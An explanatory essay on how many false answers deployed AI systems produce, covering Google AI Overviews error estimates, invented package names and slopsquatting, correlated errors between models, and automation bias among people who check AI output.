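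Such a forecast could help with a known danger, such as a model giving instructions for making a toxic chemical, one of the behaviours studied. Applying it to hallucination is harder. The developer would need to specify the false statement or have a grader that recognises it reliably, but nobody has thought of most of the false statements a chatbot will make next year. The forecast also depends on future prompts resembling the tested ones, so it could miss a failure that starts when people use the chatbot for something new.

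## From an error rate to a number of false answers

In April 2026, the New York Times reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes above the ordinary search results, were giving tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This is probably the best-known estimate of how many false answers a deployed system produces. It multiplies an error rate from a set of test questions by the number of Google searches, and both numbers have problems.

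### The test behind the estimate

The newspaper asked Oumi, a startup that makes software for checking AI output, to run the test. Oumi put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. It also found that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct Overviews in October and 56% in February.

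*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that these percentages come from fewer answers than the reports suggest. Oumi analysed an Overview only if it could find every cited passage on the linked page. The 91% figure is therefore based on 1,609 Overviews, little more than a third of the questions. Sampling error alone gives it a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, and the excluded Overviews may have been more or less accurate than those analysed.

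The 37% and 56% match a chart of only the 158 questions that had usable Overviews in both rounds. In that chart they are shares of all Overviews, right or wrong, and as shares of the correct ones they would be 42% and 60%. The newspaper's figure for February is still about right, because the larger set of 1,609 gives 57%. The rise in unsupported answers is too big to be chance. The improvement in accuracy on the same 158 questions, from 89% to 94%, amounts to about eight questions and is less certain.

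Oumi also counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question asked, even if something else in it was false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death. The share of Overviews with at least one false claim could therefore be higher than 9%.

But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, so the 56% can't be used to count false answers. The share also depends heavily on the method. Oumi found that the cited passages failed to support 33% of claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11% of 98,020 claims in Overviews on trending searches were unsupported, and that only 2.7% of the claims contradicted a cited page. It used different searches and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, which makes support easier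 to find.

### How one study produced three totals

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If 9% of them produced a wrong answer, that would be 450 billion wrong answers a year, 1.2 billion a day or 51 million an hour.

TechSpot instead gave more than 57 million false answers an hour, because it rounded the error rate to one in ten. In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) kept the 9% but assumed that only half of all searches show an Overview, which halves the total to 225 billion a year. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

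| Searches that show an Overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 100% | 9% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 43% | 9% | 194 billion | 22 million |
| 18% | 9% | 81 billion | 9 million |
| 43% | 5% | 108 billion | 12 million |
| 43% | 1% | 22 billion | 2.5 million |

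The 43% is an estimate from the web analytics company Similarweb for July 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports it alongside Semrush's estimate of 48%, and gives 13–20% for a year earlier. The 18% comes from Pew Research Center, which recorded the searches of a panel of users in March 2025. Chandler's assumption of half is therefore a bit high, but much closer than assuming that every search shows an Overview.

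The share of searches that return an AI answer differs widely between studies of different kinds of search. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 13.7% of their sample of trending searches in March and April 2026, and about two-thirds of that sample concerned sport or entertainment. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found them on 96.4% of health questions put to Google in September. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which covers 243 countries, found AI answers on 65% of general-knowledge searches and 13% of shopping searches in 2025.

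Most searches without an Overview are very different from the questions in SimpleQA. For example, someone who types a shop's name to reach its website isn't asking a factual question. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions showed an Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Leaving out searches without an Overview therefore makes the remaining searches a better match for SimpleQA, though still not a good one.

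### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

The evidence for errors in the test is good, although it comes from Google. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. They removed many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and balanced the topics. They then dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting sources. They also corrected some reference answers and accepted a range of values for numerical ones. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search from 54.0% to 58.4%.

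If faulty reference answers accounted for about four points of the 9% error rate, the Overviews' real error rate on the test would be about 5%, and the estimated number of wrong answers would fall by about 44%. The effect on the Overviews could be smaller or larger, since the four-point difference comes from a model working without search.

Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on the original and the cleaned test. This is a weak defence because, after cleaning the test, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to keep it difficult. That brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's score back down to 55.6%, almost the same as its 55.1% on the original. The similar scores therefore give little indication of how many reference answers were wrong. Oumi could have replied better by reporting how the Overviews scored on the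 cleaned questions, which come from the set it had already used.

Google is also right that SimpleQA's questions, which were selected to be hard for GPT-4, don't resemble ordinary searches. But this doesn't prove that the real error rate is lower. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that the test was meant for models without internet access. The questions may be easier for a search engine than they look, because each one came with at least two web pages as references. Many real questions have no page that answers them, or have several that disagree.

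The Overviews may do worse on some kinds of question, such as those about health. Agnoli and colleagues used a model to grade Overviews for 3,611 health questions against criteria that doctors had written. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it. These questions were unusually long and came from a benchmark, so they aren't a fair sample of health searches either.

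Google could measure the error rate of Overviews by having people check those shown for a random sample of real searches. The New York Times quotes a 28% error rate for Gemini 3 from Google's own tests, but that is for the model working alone. Google says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, which is plausible but doesn't establish their error rate.

Some readers objected that Oumi had used AI to check AI. GPT-5 produced the 9% by comparing each answer with the reference answer, a fairly easy task. HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, had the harder task of judging whether the cited passages supported each claim. Webb reports very few mistakes in a hand check of 25 Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues tested an earlier, public version of HallOumi++ on 100 statements, and it agreed with human coders on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the program marked a statement as unsupported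 when the coders thought the source supported it. If the newer version has the same tendency, the 56% is too high, but this wouldn't affect the 9%.

### What people would have read instead

Oumi's study also does not compare the Overviews with ordinary search results. As The Decoder points out, websites contain errors too, and the important question is whether people get more correct information with the Overviews than without them.

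People who get a false answer from an Overview might or might not have made the same mistake without it. One Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. A Wikipedia page it cited gave both years, so someone reading that page might also have got the year wrong. A data analyst in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death. A news headline about the death appeared directly below, so he would have been better off without the Overview.

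Suppose, for illustration, that 9% of people who read an Overview come away with a wrong answer, and that 6% would have done so with ordinary results. The Overviews then add three wrong answers per 100 searches, not the nine that the simple multiplication gives. If 12% would have come away with a wrong answer from ordinary results, the Overviews reduce the number of wrong answers.

Research on source quality gives only a rough idea of which case is closer to the truth, partly because a summary of a credible source can still be inaccurate. Xu and colleagues scored websites' credibility from 0 to 1. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the top link, which people are most likely to read, averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the Overviews' sources in the same searches. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited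 for health questions scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria.

A randomised experiment would be more informative, and researchers have already run one on a related question. In early 2026, they recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed the Overviews for a randomly chosen group. ProMarket reports that an Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. Xu and colleagues, citing the same research, add that users reported no gain in satisfaction. But a person who has just read a convincing false answer may be satisfied with it. Researchers could compare the accuracy of the two groups' beliefs by asking both factual questions about what they had searched for.

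### Why chance matters so little at high volume

One person who asks ten questions may get no wrong answers or three. Over billions of answers, such differences average out. If each of n answers has the same probability p of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is n × p. If the errors are also independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number typically varies, is

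√(n × p × (1 − p))

The number of false answers falls within about two standard deviations of its expected value 95% of the time. The table shows this range for an error rate of 9%.

| Answers | Expected wrong answers | 95% range | Range as a share of the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | ± 6 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 900 | ± 56 | 6% |
| 1 million | 90,000 | ± 560 | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 90 million | ± 18,000 | 0.02% |

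Almost all the uncertainty in a count this large comes from the error rate and the volume of use. If the true error rate were 8% instead of 9%, a billion answers would contain 10 million fewer errors, a difference over 500 times the variation expected from chance. Reporting the total to the nearest million makes little sense when the error rate was measured on the wrong kind of questions.

Real errors aren't independent, because many people ask the same question and may get the same false answer. This doesn't change the expected number of false answers, but it makes the actual number vary more from day to day. News events can also add to this variation. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission to the Moon, Overviews appeared on 32.1% of Xu and colleagues' trending searches, more than twice the usual share.

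High volume also makes rare errors routine. If 43% of Google searches show an Overview, Google shows about 5.9 billion Overviews a day. An error that occurs once in a billion answers would then happen about six times a day. A chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a day would make the same error once in 2,700 years on average. Even if Google checked 300,000 random Overviews and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100,000, or 59,000 dangerous errors a day.

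### How far the error rate must fall

For the number of wrong answers to stay level while use grows, the error rate has to fall in proportion:

new error rate = old error rate × old volume / new volume

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If use per person and the kinds of questions stayed the same, the volume of answers grew by half, and the error rate had to fall by a third to keep the number of wrong answers constant. In a hypothetical case where each user gets ten factual answers a week, an error rate of 6% in October 2025 would mean 480 million wrong answers a week. The rate would have to fall to 4% by September 2026 to give the same number.

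OpenAI's published figures don't show whether this happened. The two upgrades from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 together lowered the answer-level error rate on flagged conversations by about 20%. That would not be enough, but OpenAI has released better models since.

Use of Google's Overviews seems to have grown faster than their accuracy improved. According to Similarweb, the share of searches with an Overview rose from 15% to 43% in a year. If the number of searches stayed constant, Google would be showing 2.9 times as many Overviews, and an error rate of 15% would have to fall to 5.2% to keep the number of wrong answers from growing. On SimpleQA, the error rate fell by 40%, from 15% to 9%. At those rates, the number of wrong answers would have grown by 72%, from about 113 billion to 194 billion a year, and the number of right answers would have roughly tripled.

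This comparison is rough, because Oumi's two tests were four months apart, not a year, and the SimpleQA error rates may not apply to ordinary searches. But the number of wrong answers still increased unless the error rate on ordinary searches fell by more than 65%, whatever its starting level.

### Changes in how people use the systems

Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in July 2025 and, according to Peec AI, 2.5 billion at its developer conference in 2026, an increase of only 25%. Combined with Similarweb's shares and a constant 5 trillion searches a year, these figures imply that the average user went from about 31 Overviews a month to about 72. An estimate that assumed constant use per person would therefore have missed most of the growth in use. Answers per user may also have grown for ChatGPT, in which case the required fall in its error rate is larger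 than a third. If they had grown by 20%, for example, the rate would have to fall by 44%.

The average Google query has also become longer as people write for a system that answers them, according to Shopifreaks (2026), which reports on Similarweb's data. Longer queries are more likely to produce an Overview. In Pew's 2025 data, 8% of searches with one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Longer queries may also get longer answers, which usually make more claims that could be wrong. Pew's typical Overview had 67 words, while those on Agnoli and colleagues' detailed health questions averaged 283, though the difference could come from the subject or the date.

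A shift towards harder questions can undo much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong, and one question in ten is hard. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. The developer then halves both error rates, but users respond by asking harder questions, so that one in five is now hard. The overall rate falls only to 2.4%. If the total number of questions also grows by half, the chatbot gives 24% more wrong answers than it did before the improvement.

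Search-based answers are also becoming more common, though from a low level in ChatGPT's case. Shopifreaks reports that the share of US desktop ChatGPT queries answered with citations grew more than fivefold in a year, to just 6.8% by May 2026. Google's Overviews, by contrast, nearly always come with citations, so an error rate measured on them is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT is wrong. An estimate for ChatGPT needs separate error rates and volumes for answers with and without search.

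## When many users receive the same false answer

An estimate such as 225 billion wrong AI Overviews a year counts every false answer, including repeats of the same error. If a thousand people each ask a different doctor the same question, the doctors who get it wrong will probably make a variety of mistakes. A thousand people who ask the same chatbot are consulting a single model. If that model has learned something false, or its search keeps returning the same misleading page, many of them will get the same wrong answer.

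Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 1,000 of them are false. These could be 1,000 different errors that each occur once, or one error that occurs 1,000 times. The answer-level error rate is 0.1% either way. If the developer carefully checks a random 1% of the answers, it will find about ten of the errors in the first case. In the second, it will almost certainly find the repeated error, and can then stop it for everyone with a single correction.

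A repeated error can do more harm before anyone finds it, though. If 1,000 voters in one town get the same wrong closing time for the polls, that could change the result of a close election, whereas 1,000 unrelated mistakes across a country probably wouldn't. People who compare answers will also find that they match, which makes the error look more credible.

In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, kept getting logged out when they switched between computers. Several emailed the company, and its support bot told them all that a policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. Customers discussed it on Reddit and Hacker News, and some cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, explained that the bot was wrong. The matching replies made the policy look real, but they also brought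 the error to the company's attention, which a wrong reply to one customer might not have done.

### Invented software packages

Some of the best measurements of repeated errors come from programming. Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from a public registry such as PyPI (for the language Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and researchers can check the names automatically.

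Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% of those from open models. The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%.

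Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Earlier versions of the paper reported 4.6–6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as invented packages. The rate was 2–3% on programmers' questions from Stack Overflow, which made up about half of the prompts, and about 5% on the rest, which a language model had written.

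Churilov's counts also show that a small share of the invented names accounted for many of the errors. The five models invented 2,282 different names and mentioned them 6,363 times. All five models invented 104 of these names, which make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the mentions. Those 104 averaged 26 mentions each, while the others averaged fewer than two. A filter that blocked the 104 names would therefore have stopped about two in five of the bad recommendations in this test, but blocking the rest would have required a list about 20 times as long.

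Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and about a quarter of the Python packages they recommended didn't exist. For one of the eight, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share was nearly half.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, put the falsehood in the question, whereas in Churilov's test the models made up the false names themselves. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfil, such as ones that name a nonexistent package or ask for something mathematically impossible, and gave them to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models responded with made-up code 54% of the time and correctly refused 31% of the time.

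That 54% is a poor guide to ordinary programming, since few real requests are impossible. The overlap between models is more informative. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on 33 of the requests (12%). If every model had an independent 54% chance of failing on every request, that would happen with about one request in 2,300. The models detected misspelled package names 86% of the time but accepted correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time. Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognising nonexistent packages. Even the largest, with 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 requests for fictional JavaScript and Rust packages.

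### Why predictable names attract attackers

A package name that a model invents once is of little use to an attacker, because nobody else may ever see it. But if the name keeps coming up, an attacker can register it and upload harmful code. Programmers who follow the model's advice then install that code instead of getting an installation error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. A name that all five of Churilov's models invent is especially attractive to attackers, since one registration could reach users of several companies' models.

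Registries can prevent some of this. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and four of the 104 shared names fall under an npm prefix that only its owner can use.

Models had repeatedly told programmers to install "huggingface-cli", a package that did not exist. In January 2024, security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under that name to test whether anyone would install it. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it was downloaded 30,000 times over the next three months. The number of people who installed it was probably lower, because programs that copy or scan the package registry also add to download counts.

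Attackers don't seem to have registered many of these names so far. Within about six months of Churilov's test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of these packages contained malware. The purpose of most of the others is unclear, because researchers and security firms also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

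Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during those months, so it was possible to test whether publication attracts registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group, so publication had no visible effect. But the main comparison had fewer than 200 names and could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

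### Whether different models make the same errors

A user who doubts an answer can ask a second chatbot, and a company can have a second model check the first one's work. Both methods work best if the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

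Some of this agreement comes from the questions. One wrong option may be much more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error. Tempting wrong answers are also a problem outside tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

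Asking the same model again is even less useful than asking a different one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested models on tasks that included checking facts and mathematical solutions. It estimated how strongly their errors were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always coinciding). The median was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model, and the average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found similar correlations, 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models, when small models estimated unknown quantities.

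The effect on a second model's usefulness is easy to calculate. If both models have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation r, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives two realistic values for r, from a test in which models judged which of two replies was better. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The table applies these values to two models with an assumed error rate of 5% each.

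| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong, per 1,000 questions | Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.07 | 5.8 | 12% |
| 0.42 | 22 | 45% |
| 1 | 50 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.42, the second model is right in 55% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. It may reveal a few more errors by giving a different wrong answer. The second model is therefore a useful check, but agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

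An open-weight model would probably have a higher error rate in practice than the leading model, even though it looks like the better checker in the table. It would then raise more false alarms for someone to sort out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that the group of models with the most independent errors didn't always have the most accurate majority vote.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 answered 16 of them (3.3%) incorrectly. That is about 30 times the rate a standard statistical model predicts from the correlation between pairs of models. Almost all models seem to fail on the same few questions, and a user who asks several chatbots one of those questions may become more confident in a false answer.

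A second model may be more useful for reviewing a piece of work for problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Using a different model for the second review therefore adds somewhat more new findings, though many are still the same.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found evidence that many errors are less stable than the package names. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions covered simple facts and civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics.

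The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. One question asked when England had last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots gave 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August. Most of the chatbots' other answers to that question were correct.

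A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 scientific claims were true. They asked about each claim ten times in the same words, and in several cases ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

A chatbot that always makes the same mistakes can have the same error rate as one whose mistakes vary. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten questions equally often. If it always gets one of them wrong and the rest right, 10% of its answers are false. The rate is also 10% if it gets each question wrong one time in ten. Asking again helps only in the second case, because the wrong answers will usually differ from the rest. In the first case, the user gets the same false answer each time, which seems to confirm it. Real chatbots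 make both kinds of error, so a user who gets the same answer three times can't tell whether it is right or a mistake the chatbot makes every time.

Outdated facts can make several chatbots wrong at once. When a benefit rate changes, models trained before the change will keep giving the old figure unless they search for the new one. TRT Haber reports that both Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the allowance for asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. Comparing Gemini's answer with Claude's wouldn't reliably have caught that error, but checking the government's website would have.

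### False answers that return as sources

A false answer can outlast the conversation if someone publishes it. Suppose a blogger copies a chatbot's false claim into an article, a search engine indexes the article, and a second chatbot finds and cites it. The second answer has a source, but that source's only basis is the first chatbot's answer. Later models may also learn the claim from the article during training. Invented references in research papers can spread similarly when other authors copy them.

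In the nearest documented case, a chatbot cited fake news articles as evidence for a false claim. This was one of 39 major errors that Full Fact (2026) counted in five months of asking chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some of the errors had disappeared when the charity asked again days later. The case doesn't show that a language model wrote the articles, and because the questions were about known falsehoods, the count doesn't measure how often chatbots cite fabricated pages in ordinary use.

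A coding tool can catch an invented package by looking up its name in the registry, until someone registers that name. After six months, people had registered about 1% of the names in Churilov's test, so a lookup would still have caught the other 99%. But it would have missed at least one package with malware.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a far higher share for coding models that run on a user's own computer. A program flagged 179 of the models' package recommendations as inventions, and about half of these names already existed on PyPI. The paper describes them as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but a classifier made that judgement from details such as the package descriptions. Of the roughly 90 flags for existing names, 36 were for "pil", the name programmers use in code for a real image library called Pillow. Several other names are similar confusions. Many of these packages therefore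 probably have nothing to do with language models, and Churilov's 1% is the better estimate of how often an invented name later becomes a real package.

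## Why users do not catch false answers

Most false answers do harm only if the person reading them fails to notice, though a coding tool can look up an invented package name automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, such as a doctor accepting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, from errors of omission, such as a doctor overlooking a dangerous drug interaction because the chatbot didn't mention it.

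According to the Report, people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Some of its evidence comes from older automation in fields such as aviation, but newer experiments, many of them in medicine, have found the same tendency with AI.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

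| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how a real product performs.

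In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with error-free advice.

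Both averages cover all six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the misled group was right on only about 62% of the others. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

However, the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy to below its baseline, so bad advice can be worse than none.

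People do not always follow wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of automated heart readings in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The share of errors that people miss depends heavily on the task, so no single figure applies to the "uncaught" step in the chain from answers to incidents.

### Why false answers look right

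A language model's errors are usually plausible. *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, a blog post by John D. Cook, gives the example of a model that might name Chicago as the capital of Illinois but wouldn't name Seattle. In the Open Data Institute's test on public services, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who knows that courts handle many family matters could easily believe this. Computer Weekly also reports that the chatbots rarely indicated that they didn't know an answer, and that they often buried key facts in long replies.

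*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured which errors people notice. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the US to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a one-line statement of a figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task.

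Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a number was mistyped, for example with two digits swapped, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count, although the rules were on every screen. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so the exact percentages may partly depend on those tables. Still, the pattern suggests that chatbot users are more likely to miss errors when they ask about subjects they don't understand well, as they often do.

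Confident, fluent wording may make people miss more errors, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed a bare rating and Beck's participants missed errors in a single plain sentence.

The way a model presents its reasoning seems to affect whether users catch its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats. Radiologists did best when the model explained its diagnosis step by step, according to HealthManagement. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because a list gives readers little to check, while a step-by-step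 explanation lets them find the faulty step.

### What checking costs

Half of Beck's participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type corrections marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. The International AI Safety Report cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less often when correcting takes effort.

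These participants also rejected fewer correct figures, which the Report doesn't mention. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66%, and the difference was not significant once Beck and colleagues accounted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people accept more figures, both correct and incorrect. That is still a problem wherever a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though the bonus may have been too small to encourage much effort.

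People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip checks when other tasks demand their attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some research in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and some in which it reduced it.

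Skipping a check can also be a sensible decision. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes, and an uncaught error wastes 30 minutes of the user's time (both figures are invented). If 10% of answers are false, a user who doesn't check loses an average of three minutes per answer, so checking saves time. If the share falls to 5%, the average loss is only a minute and a half, and a user who wants to save time will stop checking. Assuming checks catch every error, the share of answers with an uncaught error then rises from zero to 5%, even though the model makes half as many errors.

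The user in this example still saves a net half a minute per answer. But an error often harms someone else, such as a patient or the client of a lawyer who didn't check a citation, and that person gains nothing from the time saved.

### When errors become rare

People who search for something, such as weapons in airport luggage or cancer in screening scans, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they are in both of these jobs. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A likely reason is that after many clear cases in a row, people become quicker to decide that there is nothing to find.

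If the same thing happens with chatbots, users could lose much of the benefit of a more accurate model. The figures in this example are invented.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Share of false answers that users miss | 30% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 70 | 20 |
| Errors uncaught | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |

Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of errors that users miss rises from 30% to 60%. The share of answers with an uncaught error stays at 3%. In every 1,000 answers, users now catch 20 errors instead of 70, so they get fewer reminders that the chatbot can be wrong. If the error rate falls below 3%, however, the share of answers with an uncaught error must also fall below 3%, even if users check nothing.

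The evidence for a low-prevalence effect with language models is indirect. The closest result comes from Lyell and Coiera's review of older kinds of automation, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes. People made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That fits the low-prevalence effect, but the variation itself could have kept people alert, whatever the average error rate.

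Beck and colleagues came close to testing the idea with errors like those of language models. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, so the first group saw four wrong figures out of ten and the second saw seven. The two groups missed about the same share of the errors in the last seven tables. But four errors in ten is still far too many to show what happens when errors are rare. A proper test would give people answers with error rates of, say, 10%, 5% and 1% and count the misses at each rate.

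Errors were also unusually common in the medical experiments. Half of the recommendations given to the misled doctors were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions given to the radiologists. By comparison, GPT-5 Thinking made a major error in 4.8% of its answers to ordinary ChatGPT prompts in August 2025. If the low-prevalence effect applies to chatbots, these experiments underestimate how often people miss errors in everyday use.

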